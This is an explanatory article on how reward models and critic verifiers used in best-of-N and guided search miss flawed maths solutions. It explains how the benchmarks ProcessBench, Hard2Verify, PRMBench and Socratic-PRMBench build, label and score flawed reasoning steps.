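# Benchmarks of flawed reasoning solutions and what they say about verifiers used in search

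## What does it mean for a verifier to miss a flawed solution?

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem, or one step of it, is correct. Verifiers are useful because a language model that fails on a hard problem once may succeed on the tenth or hundredth try. One model, the generator, writes many candidate solutions, and the verifier picks which one to submit. If the verifier picks a wrong solution, the extra attempts are wasted, so researchers test verifiers on collections of worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, in which someone has already marked the wrong steps. A verifier does well on such a benchmark if it finds the marked errors and accepts the correct steps, though in actual use it judges solutions that nobody has marked.

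### One wrong step, several kinds of verifier

Take a small problem. A rectangular garden measures 4 metres by 6 metres, and fencing costs 5 dollars a metre. What does it cost to fence the garden all the way round? Suppose the generator writes:

1. The garden has sides of 4 metres and 6 metres.
2. The fence therefore needs 4 × 6 = 24 metres.
3. At 5 dollars a metre, it costs 24 × 5 = 120 dollars.

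Step 2 is wrong. It computes the area, but a fence follows the perimeter, which is 2 × (4 + 6) = 20 metres. The right answer is 100 dollars.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a trained verifier that gives a whole solution one score, such as 0.3, estimating the probability that the solution is correct. Training one doesn't require people to mark individual steps. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues used a generator to write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict that label.

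A process reward model (PRM) is a trained verifier that scores every step. On the fence problem, a good PRM might return 0.98, 0.10 and 0.12. Step 3 scores low even though 24 × 5 is 120, because the multiplication starts from a wrong number. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained their PRM to predict whether the steps *so far* are correct, so everything after the first major mistake counts as incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) instead stopped the training signal at the first wrong step.

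A critic model is a general language model prompted to check a solution and report errors. Its output is text, such as a remark that step 2 uses the area where the problem calls for the perimeter. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates critic models and PRMs on the same test. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) counts simpler methods, such as unit tests and majority votes, as verifiers. The simplest verifier compares the final answer with a known one.

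ORMs and PRMs are less distinct in practice than these definitions suggest. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORMs agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels used to train them, though they warn that this may be specific to their dataset of grade-school word problems. Some PRMs, in turn, largely grade the answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that four openly available PRMs gave their lowest step score to the last step, which normally holds the answer, in more than 40% of responses.

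### From scores to a chosen solution

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N, which draws N complete solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used N = 100, and Lightman and colleagues went up to 1,860. A common variant, weighted voting, adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

Guided search applies the verifier earlier, to unfinished solutions. In the beam search of *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), the generator writes N candidates for the next step, a PRM scores them, and only the top M go on to the next round. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model guided by a PRM reached about the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets. But a scoring mistake has longer-lasting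 consequences here than in best-of-N. If the PRM gives step 2 of the fence solution a high score, every continuation from there starts with 24 metres of fence. The search may also drop a correct step that the PRM scores too low, along with whatever would have followed.

Best-of-N with a PRM needs one more ingredient, since a PRM returns a list of scores and a ranking needs a single number. The usual choices, as *Adaptive Rectification Sampling for Test-Time Compute Scaling* (2025) sets them out, are the product of the step scores, their minimum, or the score of the final step alone. They can disagree about the same pair of solutions:

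| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten steps at 0.95 each | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.99, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The minimum selects A. The product selects B despite its doubtful middle step, because each of A's ten steps lowers its product a little. The last-step score also selects B, since it ignores the middle step. If that step is really an error, the PRM correctly gave it a low score, and the miss comes from the rule for combining scores.

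How much the method of combining step scores matters depends on how the PRM got its training labels. Lightman and colleagues, whose labels came from people, treated the product of the scores as the probability that every step is correct. They solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a negligible difference, and they note that the product is slightly biased against long solutions. Many later PRMs learned from Monte Carlo estimates, which are made by having a model finish the solution several times from a given step (eight times in the work of Zhang and colleagues) and recording how often the final answer is right. Each score is then a forecast about the rest of the solution, so multiplying several of them counts the same prospects repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last-step score worked markedly better for these PRMs, while the product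 and minimum suited PRMs with labels from people or from a language-model judge. They add that using only the last score departs from the original purpose of a PRM, which seems fair because it leaves the intermediate scores unused.

### Two failures with one name

Papers use "false positive" for two different failures, sometimes within the same paper, which makes the two easy to confuse.

In one sense, a verifier misses a flawed solution when it accepts one with a wrong result. The fence solution ends in 120 dollars, but the right answer is 100, so a verifier that gives the solution 0.9 has produced a false positive. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this kind of miss in incorrect programs that pass an incomplete set of unit tests. An appendix by Lightman and colleagues gives an example from mathematics. Alice and Bob each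 hold a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted five favourable outcomes out of thirty, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The PRM gave the faulty count a high score.

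In the other use, the final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. If the garden measured 3 metres by 6 metres and the generator made the same mistake, it would calculate 3 × 6 = 18 metres of fence and 18 × 5 = 90 dollars. The correct perimeter, 2 × (3 + 6), is also 18 metres, so 90 dollars is correct. A check that compares only final answers will always pass this right-answer flawed solution. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) call such solutions "false positives", as do Lightman and colleagues in their main text. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is devoted to them. One of its examples is a solution that assumes three values of an unknown function without giving a reason and reaches the expected answer.

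In the 3-by-6 garden example, the answer check accepts a flawed solution, which can happen without a trained verifier. A PRM can also fail on this solution by giving step 2 a high score. Anyone who then grades the chosen solution by its final answer will record a success. In the broad sense, a verifier misses a flawed solution whenever it accepts one that contains a wrong step, whether or not the final answer is correct.

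### Two rates that sound alike

Suppose a verifier accepts every solution that scores above some threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of flawed solutions that it accepts, and its true-positive rate is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The false discovery rate has a different denominator: it is the share of *accepted* solutions that are in fact flawed. Take 100 solutions to one hard problem, 80 of them flawed:

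| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Correct | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The verifier accepts 8 of the 80 flawed solutions, a false-positive rate of 10%, and 18 of the 20 correct ones, a true-positive rate of 90%. Although both rates look good, 8 of the 26 accepted solutions are flawed. A random pick from the accepted solutions would therefore be flawed about 31% of the time (the false discovery rate), and drawing more solutions from the same generator would not lower that rate. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling.

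The gap widens as correct solutions get rarer. If only 50 of 1,000 solutions are correct and the same verifier's rates don't change, it accepts 95 of the 950 flawed solutions and 45 of the 50 correct ones, so about 68% of what it accepts is flawed. (The example keeps the rates fixed for simplicity, but Iyengar found that the accuracy of language-model judges varies with the difficulty of the task.) To work out what share of accepted solutions are flawed, a user therefore needs the true-positive rate and the mix of solutions that the generator supplies, as well as the false-positive rate.

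Published papers do not always use these terms as defined here. The "false positive rate" that Wang and colleagues report is the share of right-answer solutions that are flawed. Because an answer check has already accepted all of those solutions, the figure is a false discovery rate. The "trace error rate" of Uesato and colleagues, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one incorrect step, is the same kind of measure. Neither figure measures the same thing as the 10% in the example above.

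### Why anyone began to label wrong steps

The first reason was training. Checking final answers labels solutions without annotators, but it marks the 3-by-6 garden solution as correct. Cobbe and colleagues had already noted that this let flawed reasoning into their training data. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution and collected labels for 1,560 solutions. With so few labels, their PRM and ORM led to nearly the same share of wrong final answers.

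OpenAI then did this on a much larger scale with PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It has about 800,000 step labels over 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Annotators labeled each step positive, negative or neutral. For most of the collection, the team used its current best PRM to rank fresh solutions and sent annotators the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, which it called "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. It then retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process, for ten rounds in all. Each of these solutions was known to contain an error that the PRM had overlooked, so labeling it was more informative than labeling an obvious blunder. Because the team selected for wrong final answers, the dataset mostly leaves out flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

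Lightman and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and evaluated it with best-of-N. The PRM chose one solution for each of 500 held-out problems, and they reported the share whose final answers matched the known ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, most later work on PRMs did the same. Best-of-N tests the verifier on its intended job, choosing solutions, but gives little evidence of whether it can find an error. Zheng and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the generator that supplied the candidates. Checking only the final answer is also a problem. A PRM that rightly marks down the 3-by-6 garden solution gets no credit for it, and may lose a point if the solution it prefers ends in a wrong answer. A PRM that accepts solutions like the garden one looks better than it is.

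Benchmarks with labelled errors, such as ProcessBench and PRMBench, avoid both difficulties by fixing the solutions in advance and testing verifiers on the individual steps. But the verifier under test did not choose the flawed solutions in the benchmark, whereas a search returns a flawed solution only when the verifier has ranked it above all the others. In early work by Cobbe and colleagues, the accuracy of the smaller verifier rose until it had about 400 solutions to choose from and then began to fall, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues, however, kept its lead up to 1,860 solutions, and only their ORM became slightly less accurate, on the easiest problems. Verifiers therefore differ in how well they perform when choosing from many solutions, and it is not yet known whether one that catches most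 of the errors in a benchmark also leaves few errors in the solutions it selects.

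## Where do the flawed solutions come from, and who labels the errors?

A benchmark of flawed solutions needs a record of where the mistakes are. ProcessBench and a later, harder benchmark called Hard2Verify contain natural errors, which models made while solving problems as they normally would and which paid experts then found and marked. PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench contain errors planted in correct solutions. Planted errors cost far less because whoever plants an error already knows which step it is in.

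### Natural errors in ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team released ProcessBench in December 2024. They took problems from the test sets of four public collections. GSM8K contains the grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published, and MATH contains the competition problems used in PRM800K. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are harder and include olympiad problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, generated the solutions.

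Before experts could mark steps, Zheng and colleagues had to decide what counted as one. Models usually separate paragraphs with blank lines, but some insert one after every short calculation and others put a whole argument in a single paragraph, so a wrong "step" could be anything from half an equation to half the solution. The team removed all the line breaks and had one of the generators, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divide each solution into paragraphs that each contained one complete step in the argument. The model was supposed to leave the wording unchanged, but it altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team discarded any whose final answer had changed.

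The same model compared each final answer with the reference answer, so that the team could choose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. The team chose 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three collections, for a total of 3,400. It also selected solutions from across the generators, so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models supplied most of them.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an entrance test, but they still found it hard to identify mistakes in someone else's solution. They told the team that they hesitated whenever they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions and told them to keep checking every step.

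Three experts independently marked each solution by naming the first wrong step or stating that there was none. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth expert joined in, until three had given the same verdict. Two experts who both rejected a solution but blamed different steps counted as disagreeing. If no three of the five experts agreed, the team discarded the solution. It also discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the annotators found no error (under 1%). In total, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions.

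The discarded 30% were probably not a random sample. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed at once on 80.1% of the correct solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. For GSM8K the figures were 95.9% and 66.7%. Experts evidently found it harder to locate an error than to confirm that there was none, so the discarded solutions probably included many whose errors were especially hard to locate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding them may have biased the benchmark away from the hardest problems, and add that such cases may have been beyond their annotators' ability. Keeping these solutions would have meant keeping unreliable labels, but a verifier in actual use has to judge such solutions too, so its ProcessBench score may slightly overstate how well it performs.

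### A worked case, and why only the first error counts

In one of the MATH cases, the task is to find the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct began correctly, stating in step 0 that cosine repeats every 360° and subtracting 360° from 568° in step 1 to get cos 208°. In step 2, it tried to bring the angle into the required range. It correctly stated that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but wrongly concluded that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and so turned cos 208° into cos(−28°). Step 3 simplifies this to cos 28°, since cosine is an even function and changing the sign of the angle makes no difference.

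That can't be right, because cos 28° is about 0.88 and cos 208° is about −0.88. Symmetry about 180° means that cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives *n* = 360 − 208 = 152. The benchmark labels this case 2 because it counts steps from zero. A solution without errors has the label −1.

Step 3 shows why Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error. The statement cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true on its own, but in this solution it carries a wrong value forward. Two careful annotators could reasonably label it differently, so ProcessBench leaves everything after the first error unlabelled. As a result, a solution with one mistake gets the same kind of label as a solution with five.

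The benchmark also doesn't record what kind of mistake the annotators found. Their instructions mentioned wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions or justifications, but Zheng and colleagues thought it impractical to have them sort errors by type. The benchmark does record where the errors occur. Many come early, typically in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH and in steps 1 to 5 for the two harder collections.

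### Right answers with wrong steps

The annotators also read the solutions whose final answers were correct. Many turned out to be flawed, and on the hardest collection more than half were:

| Problem set | Generators | Right-answer solutions | Flawed among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 10 | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 8 | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
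| Omni-MATH | 8 | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Each share is the false discovery rate of an answer check on this sample. The team balanced the sample across generators instead of drawing it at random, so the Omni-MATH share doesn't establish that half of all correct answers to those problems rest on bad reasoning. In a random draw of right answers, the strongest models would have supplied more of the solutions. This may not matter much, since Zheng and colleagues saw no generator with a notably higher rate than the rest. If, as the agreement figures suggest, flawed solutions with right answers divided the annotators more often than sound ones did, then discarding contested solutions lowered the shares.

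ProcessBench's annotators were instructed to count the lack of a necessary justification as an error. An olympiad solution therefore counts as flawed if it assumes that a pattern in three small cases continues, even if it states the correct number. This gap is serious in a proof but may not matter to someone who only wants the number. ProcessBench doesn't record error types, so its labels don't show how many of the 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions contain a false statement and how many only leave something unproved.

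The rise from 3.5% to 51.8% is more reliable than any single figure. The generators differ between the rows, partly because a programming bug removed two of them from MATH. But the shares rose even though the team left out the four models with the lowest accuracy for OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, so harder problems are a likelier explanation than the change in generators.

Of the 2,221 flawed solutions in ProcessBench, 521 (just under a quarter) reach the right answer and the other 1,700 reach a wrong one. A verifier can therefore find most of the flawed solutions by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, though it still has to identify the step that contains the error.

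### Frontier proofs and stricter marking in Hard2Verify

Pandit, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research designed *Hard2Verify* (October 2025) to make that shortcut mostly unavailable. By their count, 78.5% of its problems are open-ended, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. Open-ended problems ask for a proof or construction and have no short answer to compare, so a verifier gains little from having seen the answer during training.

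The 80 problems come from ten sets of competition papers that appeared in 2024 or 2025. Nearly half are from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and twelve are from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest models at the time, each wrote one solution to every problem without web search or code. The prompt asked for a formal proof in explicitly marked steps, so nobody had to divide the text afterwards. The team removed unusable responses, including some that consisted of a few long, dense steps, and kept 200.

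Marking the responses took more than 500 hours. Pandit and colleagues hired 52 annotators through a company called Turing, and 35 of them had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The researchers first ran a pilot in which they marked three responses themselves and revised the instructions. Each response then went to one annotator for grading, and others reviewed the grading in three rounds. A response took 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review on average, and the longest took up to four hours. Annotators had the official solutions and a reminder that other approaches could be just as valid. They could also use mathematical software and language models.

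This procedure has different weaknesses from the one behind ProcessBench. A reviewer who sees an existing verdict may be more likely to agree with it than an expert who marks the solution from scratch. But all 200 responses sent to the annotators entered the benchmark, so disagreement did not remove difficult cases.

Hard2Verify's marking rules are also stricter. School examiners often "carry an error forward", so a pupil who makes one slip and then reasons correctly from the wrong number loses marks only once. Pandit and colleagues forbid this. In the fence problem, where step 2 computed the area instead of the perimeter, ProcessBench would record only step 2 as an error. Hard2Verify would also mark step 3 wrong, because that step multiplies the wrong length by 5 dollars. A later step that doesn't depend on the error can still count as correct.

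Other rules deal with gaps. If a proof works through one case but offers only "follows by a similar argument" for another, the annotator has to work out whether it does. A missing case is awkward to mark because there is no wrong sentence to mark. In the instructions' example, a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately but, among the positives, considers only the integers. The annotator marks the conclusion of the positive case as wrong, along with every step that relies on it. If the proof as a whole leaves out a case, the annotator marks the last step as wrong.

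The errors found under these rules can be subtle. On a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point, then equated their coefficients as if the polynomials were equal everywhere. Different polynomials can agree at one point, so this doesn't show that their coefficients match. Each formula in such a passage may look fine, so a reader has to check whether the evidence supports the claim.

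The annotators marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct and 780 wrong. A much smaller share of whole solutions was correct. The accuracy rates that Pandit and colleagues report imply that 42 of the 200 responses are correct from beginning to end. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were completely correct. Some of the 780 wrong steps follow from earlier errors. A false lemma in step 3 can make half a dozen later steps wrong even if they follow validly from it, so the number of wrong steps depends heavily on how early a proof goes wrong.

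### Planted errors in PRMBench

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, January 2025) starts with solutions from PRM800K in which every step was correct. GPT-4o was instructed to introduce one particular kind of fault, with a separate prompt for each kind. An automatic filter then removed rewrites that didn't have the required structure. The finished dataset has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. An average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty, and the first fault comes at about step 8.

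There are nine categories. In the table below, the first three examples come from the dataset and the next five are simple illustrations.

| Category | What the solution contains | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | a step that adds nothing | repeating a division "to confirm" it | 758 |
| Non-circular logic | an argument that assumes its own conclusion | assuming that an expression equals 2 in order to show that it does | 758 |
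| Empirical soundness | a conflict with established facts | using a formula for the sum of two sines where the problem has a product | 757 |
| Step consistency | two steps that contradict each other | giving the garden's sides as 4 and 6 metres, then calculating with 4 and 8 | 758 |
| Domain consistency | a rule that holds only elsewhere | finding the garden's perimeter with the formula for a circle | 757 |
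| Confidence invariance | a false claim made with great certainty | "The perimeter is undoubtedly the product of the sides" | 757 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | a missing condition | dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 | 756 |
| Deception resistance | a small change that still looks right | writing the perimeter as 2 × 4 + 6, without the brackets | 750 |
| Multi-solution consistency | no fault at all | a correct solution by a different route | 165 |

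The ninth category tests whether a verifier accepts unfamiliar but valid approaches. Its solutions come from QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, and the researchers filtered out the incorrect ones. GPT-4o inserted errors into the other 6,051 cases.

The categories overlap. Song and colleagues describe domain errors and over-confident errors as special types of conflict with established facts. The fence mistake could go under any of the three, depending on whether the writer states the area formula plainly, presents it as a rule borrowed from another problem, or insists that it is right. A difference between a verifier's results on two categories may therefore reflect the wording of GPT-4o's instructions as much as any difference in the mathematics.

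In the dataset's example of redundancy, a scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy and 1.50 dollars in the United States, and the task is to convert 1,000,000 lire into dollars. The original solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 to get 0.00125, then multiplies by 1,000,000 to get 1,250. GPT-4o added two true steps, one repeating the division and the other repeating the multiplication. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps don't make a solution incorrect, but they count them as faults because they waste computation and make the argument harder to follow.

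It is reasonable to want a well-written solution to avoid redundant steps, but a verifier that only has to pick out a correct solution has no reason to reject the gelato calculation. Some verifiers have even been trained to accept redundant steps. Song and colleagues remark that the neutral label in PRM training data often goes to such steps, and Zheng and colleagues treated neutral steps as positive when they trained a PRM on PRM800K. If a PRM trained this way accepts a needless repetition, it is behaving as trained, but PRMBench counts a missed error. The 758 redundancy cases therefore don't measure the ability to detect wrong reasoning.

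The circular cases are another matter. One problem gives *x*² − *x* − 1 = 0 and asks for the value of *x*³ − 2*x* + 1, which is 2. GPT-4o's version proposes the value 2 "for verification", puts it into an equation, rearranges a little and declares the assumption confirmed. The answer is right but the argument never establishes it, so this is a genuine right-answer flawed solution. (The substitution *x*² = *x* + 1, which the solution makes along the way, would have been enough for an honest derivation.)

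### How good are the planted labels?

Five volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent checked 10% of the cases in PRMBench. They judged whether each altered solution was a plausible attempt with an error of the intended kind, and whether it really differed from the original. Over 92% of the cases passed the first check and over 98% passed the second. If the unchecked cases are similar, up to 8% of the dataset, or nearly 500 cases, contain an implausible error, an error of the wrong kind or perhaps no error at all. The volunteers judged each case as a whole, whereas Hard2Verify's annotators went through the step labels one by one.

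A case that Song and colleagues present as representative shows how step-level labels can go wrong. The problem is to multiply (1 + cos π/8), (1 + cos 3π/8), (1 + cos 5π/8) and (1 + cos 7π/8). The first seven steps correctly reduce this to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8), which equals 1/8. GPT-4o then inserted its error by using the formula for the *sum* of two sines. The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but step 9 only states the sum formula, which is a true identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it accurately. The first false calculation is in step 12, where the two angles should have been halved but were not. Step 14 is also labeled wrong, although it correctly states that none of this helps with the original product. Step 15 gives the correct value of 1/8 without deriving it.

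The last step then reads, "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x," and is labeled "correct". A model trying to solve the problem would be unlikely to mention a mistake it hadn't detected. GPT-4o could mention this one because it had inserted it. A single case can't show how often such traces occur, but the plausibility check did let an obvious one into the finished dataset.

The labels on steps 9 to 11 can be defended, because those steps belong to a useless detour and a strict reader might reject the whole detour from its first line. Hard2Verify's annotators would similarly reject steps built on an error. But their instructions include the rule and worked examples, whereas PRMBench largely leaves GPT-4o to decide how far the faulty passage extends.

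### Socratic-PRMBench, a benchmark almost without human labels

In *Socratic-PRMBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) take the automation further. They classify errors by six patterns of reasoning, which they trace back to Socrates: restating the problem, breaking it into parts, gathering the relevant facts, deducing, checking earlier steps, and combining results. Within these patterns they distinguish 20 types of error. For instance, an error in breaking up a problem might be a plan for solving a differential equation that omits the given point on the curve, which leaves the constant in the solution undetermined and affects every later step.

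Li and colleagues first had GPT-4o rewrite 19,000 existing solutions so that each step was labeled with its pattern. They trained a Qwen model on these and had it solve new problems, mostly from the same collections that ProcessBench draws on. They kept a solution if its final answer was right and GPT-4o approved every step. GPT-4o then inserted an error of a specified type, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the result looked plausible and contained the intended type of error. Gemini accepted 92.7% of the cases, which left 2,995. Three volunteers checked a tenth of the data by the same criteria and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time.

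The original solutions are treated as correct because they reach the right answer and a language model approved them, but ProcessBench shows that solutions to olympiad problems often contain a flaw even when the answer is right. If GPT-4o missed a natural error in an original, the benchmark labels that step correct and penalises any verifier that flags it. Gemini could confirm only the planted errors it recognised, so an error too subtle for it to notice was unlikely to enter the benchmark. Li and colleagues then test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark they helped to make, which gives those two models a questionable advantage.

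One of the six patterns, checking earlier steps, also conflicts with PRMBench. Li and colleagues treat such checks as a legitimate part of reasoning and count an error only if the check misses a mistake or introduces a new one, though they have separate categories for other kinds of redundancy. By that standard, the second division in the gelato problem would be a successful check. A verifier can't satisfy both benchmarks by learning what a mathematical error is, because the two define errors differently here.

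### What planting controls and what it loses

The main advantage of planting errors is that researchers can choose which kinds to test. A researcher who suspects that verifiers overlook missing conditions can create 756 cases with missing conditions. Natural errors occur in whatever proportions the generators produce, and nobody has sorted those in ProcessBench by type. Planting also supplies a correct original for every flawed solution, so researchers can compare a verifier's scores before and after the change while keeping the problem and most of the text the same. The process is also easy to repeat. Song and colleagues used a similar method to make about 5,500 more cases in physics, chemistry and biology, while each of the 200 responses in Hard2Verify took about two and a half hours of expert time.

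Song and colleagues built PRMBench with about 750 cases in each of eight categories, so a needless repetition has the same weight as a contradiction, however often a generator makes either error. The average result therefore doesn't estimate how many errors a verifier would catch in real solutions, unless someone measures how common each type is and reweights the results.

Pandit and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that injected errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. They offer no measurements to support this, but the reasoning is persuasive. The step cos θ = cos(180° − θ) was part of the route to the answer that the model rated most likely, and another model with similar training may well rate it highly too. GPT-4o, by contrast, was given the correct solution and told to add an error. The result can be clumsier than a natural error, as in the sine example, or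 subtler, if the instructions ask for a trap. Neither kind is clearly related to the mistakes a verifier has to catch in a generator's own solutions.

Natural errors also have limits, mainly because they come from particular generators. ProcessBench contains mistakes made by Qwen and Llama models from 2024, and a newer model may no longer make many of them and may make others instead. Hard2Verify used generators closer to the frontier at the time of its release, but it has only three generators and 80 problems. Its solutions to the same problem are also not independent tests, because the models may go wrong at the same step.

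The benchmarks also differ in how many wholly correct solutions they contain. These are needed to measure a verifier's true-positive rate, the share of correct solutions it accepts. ProcessBench has 1,179, but Hard2Verify has only 42, so a single solution shifts the measured rate by more than two percentage points. In PRMBench, only 165 solutions are meant to be free of faults, all generated by one model, QwQ. Socratic-PRMBench contains only flawed solutions, so it can show whether a verifier wrongly rejects individual steps but not how often the verifier would accept a wholly correct solution.

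## What do the benchmark scores measure?

Researchers who test a verifier on ProcessBench or PRMBench reduce thousands of verdicts to one number, an F1 score for ProcessBench or a PRMScore for PRMBench, and use it to rank the verifier against others. Neither number is a false-positive rate, and a reader cannot work out from either one how many flawed solutions the verifier accepts.

### ProcessBench F1

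For each solution in ProcessBench, the verifier returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. Zheng and colleagues then calculate two accuracies. The error accuracy, *e*, is the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names exactly the step that the experts marked. The correct accuracy, *c*, is the share of correct solutions for which it returns −1, which is its true-positive rate. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

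F1 = 2*ec* / (*e* + *c*)

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model prompted as a critic, passed every correct GSM8K solution but located only 7.7% of the errors. Its F1 is 14.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 53.9. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. The team computes F1 separately for the four problem sets and averages the results, so the 400 GSM8K cases count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

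ProcessBench's F1 differs from the usual F1, which combines recall, the share of the wanted items that a classifier finds, with precision, the share of its finds that are right. Precision depends on how common the wanted items are. ProcessBench instead combines two accuracies, one measured only on flawed solutions and the other only on correct ones, so neither depends on the mix of the two. This makes scores easier to compare across problem sets, but F1 can't replace the false discovery rate, which does depend on that mix.

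### Equal scores, different mistakes

Suppose verifier A catches 70% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of correct ones, while verifier B catches 90% and passes 70%. Both have the same F1:

2 × 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 0.7875, or 78.75 on the benchmark's scale

If each verifier accepts every flawed solution that it doesn't catch, A accepts 30 of every 100 flawed solutions and B accepts 10, even though they have the same score. B is stricter, but it also rejects 30 of every 100 correct solutions, while A rejects 10. Whether that tradeoff helps a search depends on how many correct solutions the search can lose and still succeed.

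Pairs like this occur in the published results:

| Problem set | Verifier | Errors located (%) | Correct solutions passed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 7.7 | 100.0 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42.5 | 7.8 | 13.1 |
| OlympiadBench | GPT-4o | 45.8 | 58.4 | 51.4 |
| OlympiadBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 35.7 | 87.3 | 50.7 |
| OlympiadBench | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 35.1 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
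| OlympiadBench | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 31.0 | 94.1 | 46.7 |

The first two models are both poor verifiers, but one accepts nearly every solution and the other rejects nearly every solution. GPT-4o and the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K score less than a point apart on OlympiadBench, yet GPT-4o rejects about 42% of the correct solutions and the PRM rejects about 13%. Zheng and colleagues report both accuracies in an appendix, which is the best starting point for seeing how a verifier fails.

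### Naming the wrong step

The comparison of A and B assumed that a verifier accepts every flawed solution whose error it fails to locate, but it may instead reject the solution for the wrong reason. In the cosine problem described earlier, the first error is in step 2, where the solution misuses a symmetry. A verifier that marks step 3 as the first error gets no credit on ProcessBench, just as if it had returned −1. It has still rejected the solution, though, which is all best-of-N would need.

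A flawed solution can therefore have three outcomes. The verifier names the right step (share *e*), names some other step (share *w*), or declares the whole solution correct (share *m*). The three shares add up to 1, and only the last is the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = *m* = 1 − *e* − *w*

The error accuracy gives only *e*. Subtracting it from 1 gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate, and the limit can be far too high. Take two more imaginary verifiers, C and D, that each judge 100 flawed solutions and pass 90% of correct ones:

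| | Right step named | Other step named | Declared correct | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 65 | 5 | 30 | 75.5 | 30% |
| D | 50 | 45 | 5 | 64.3 | 5% |

C's F1 is 11 points higher, but it accepts six times as many flawed solutions. The same could happen with A and B. If A marked the wrong step in 25 of the 30 flawed solutions it got wrong, it would accept only the other 5, while B might accept all 10 that it got wrong.

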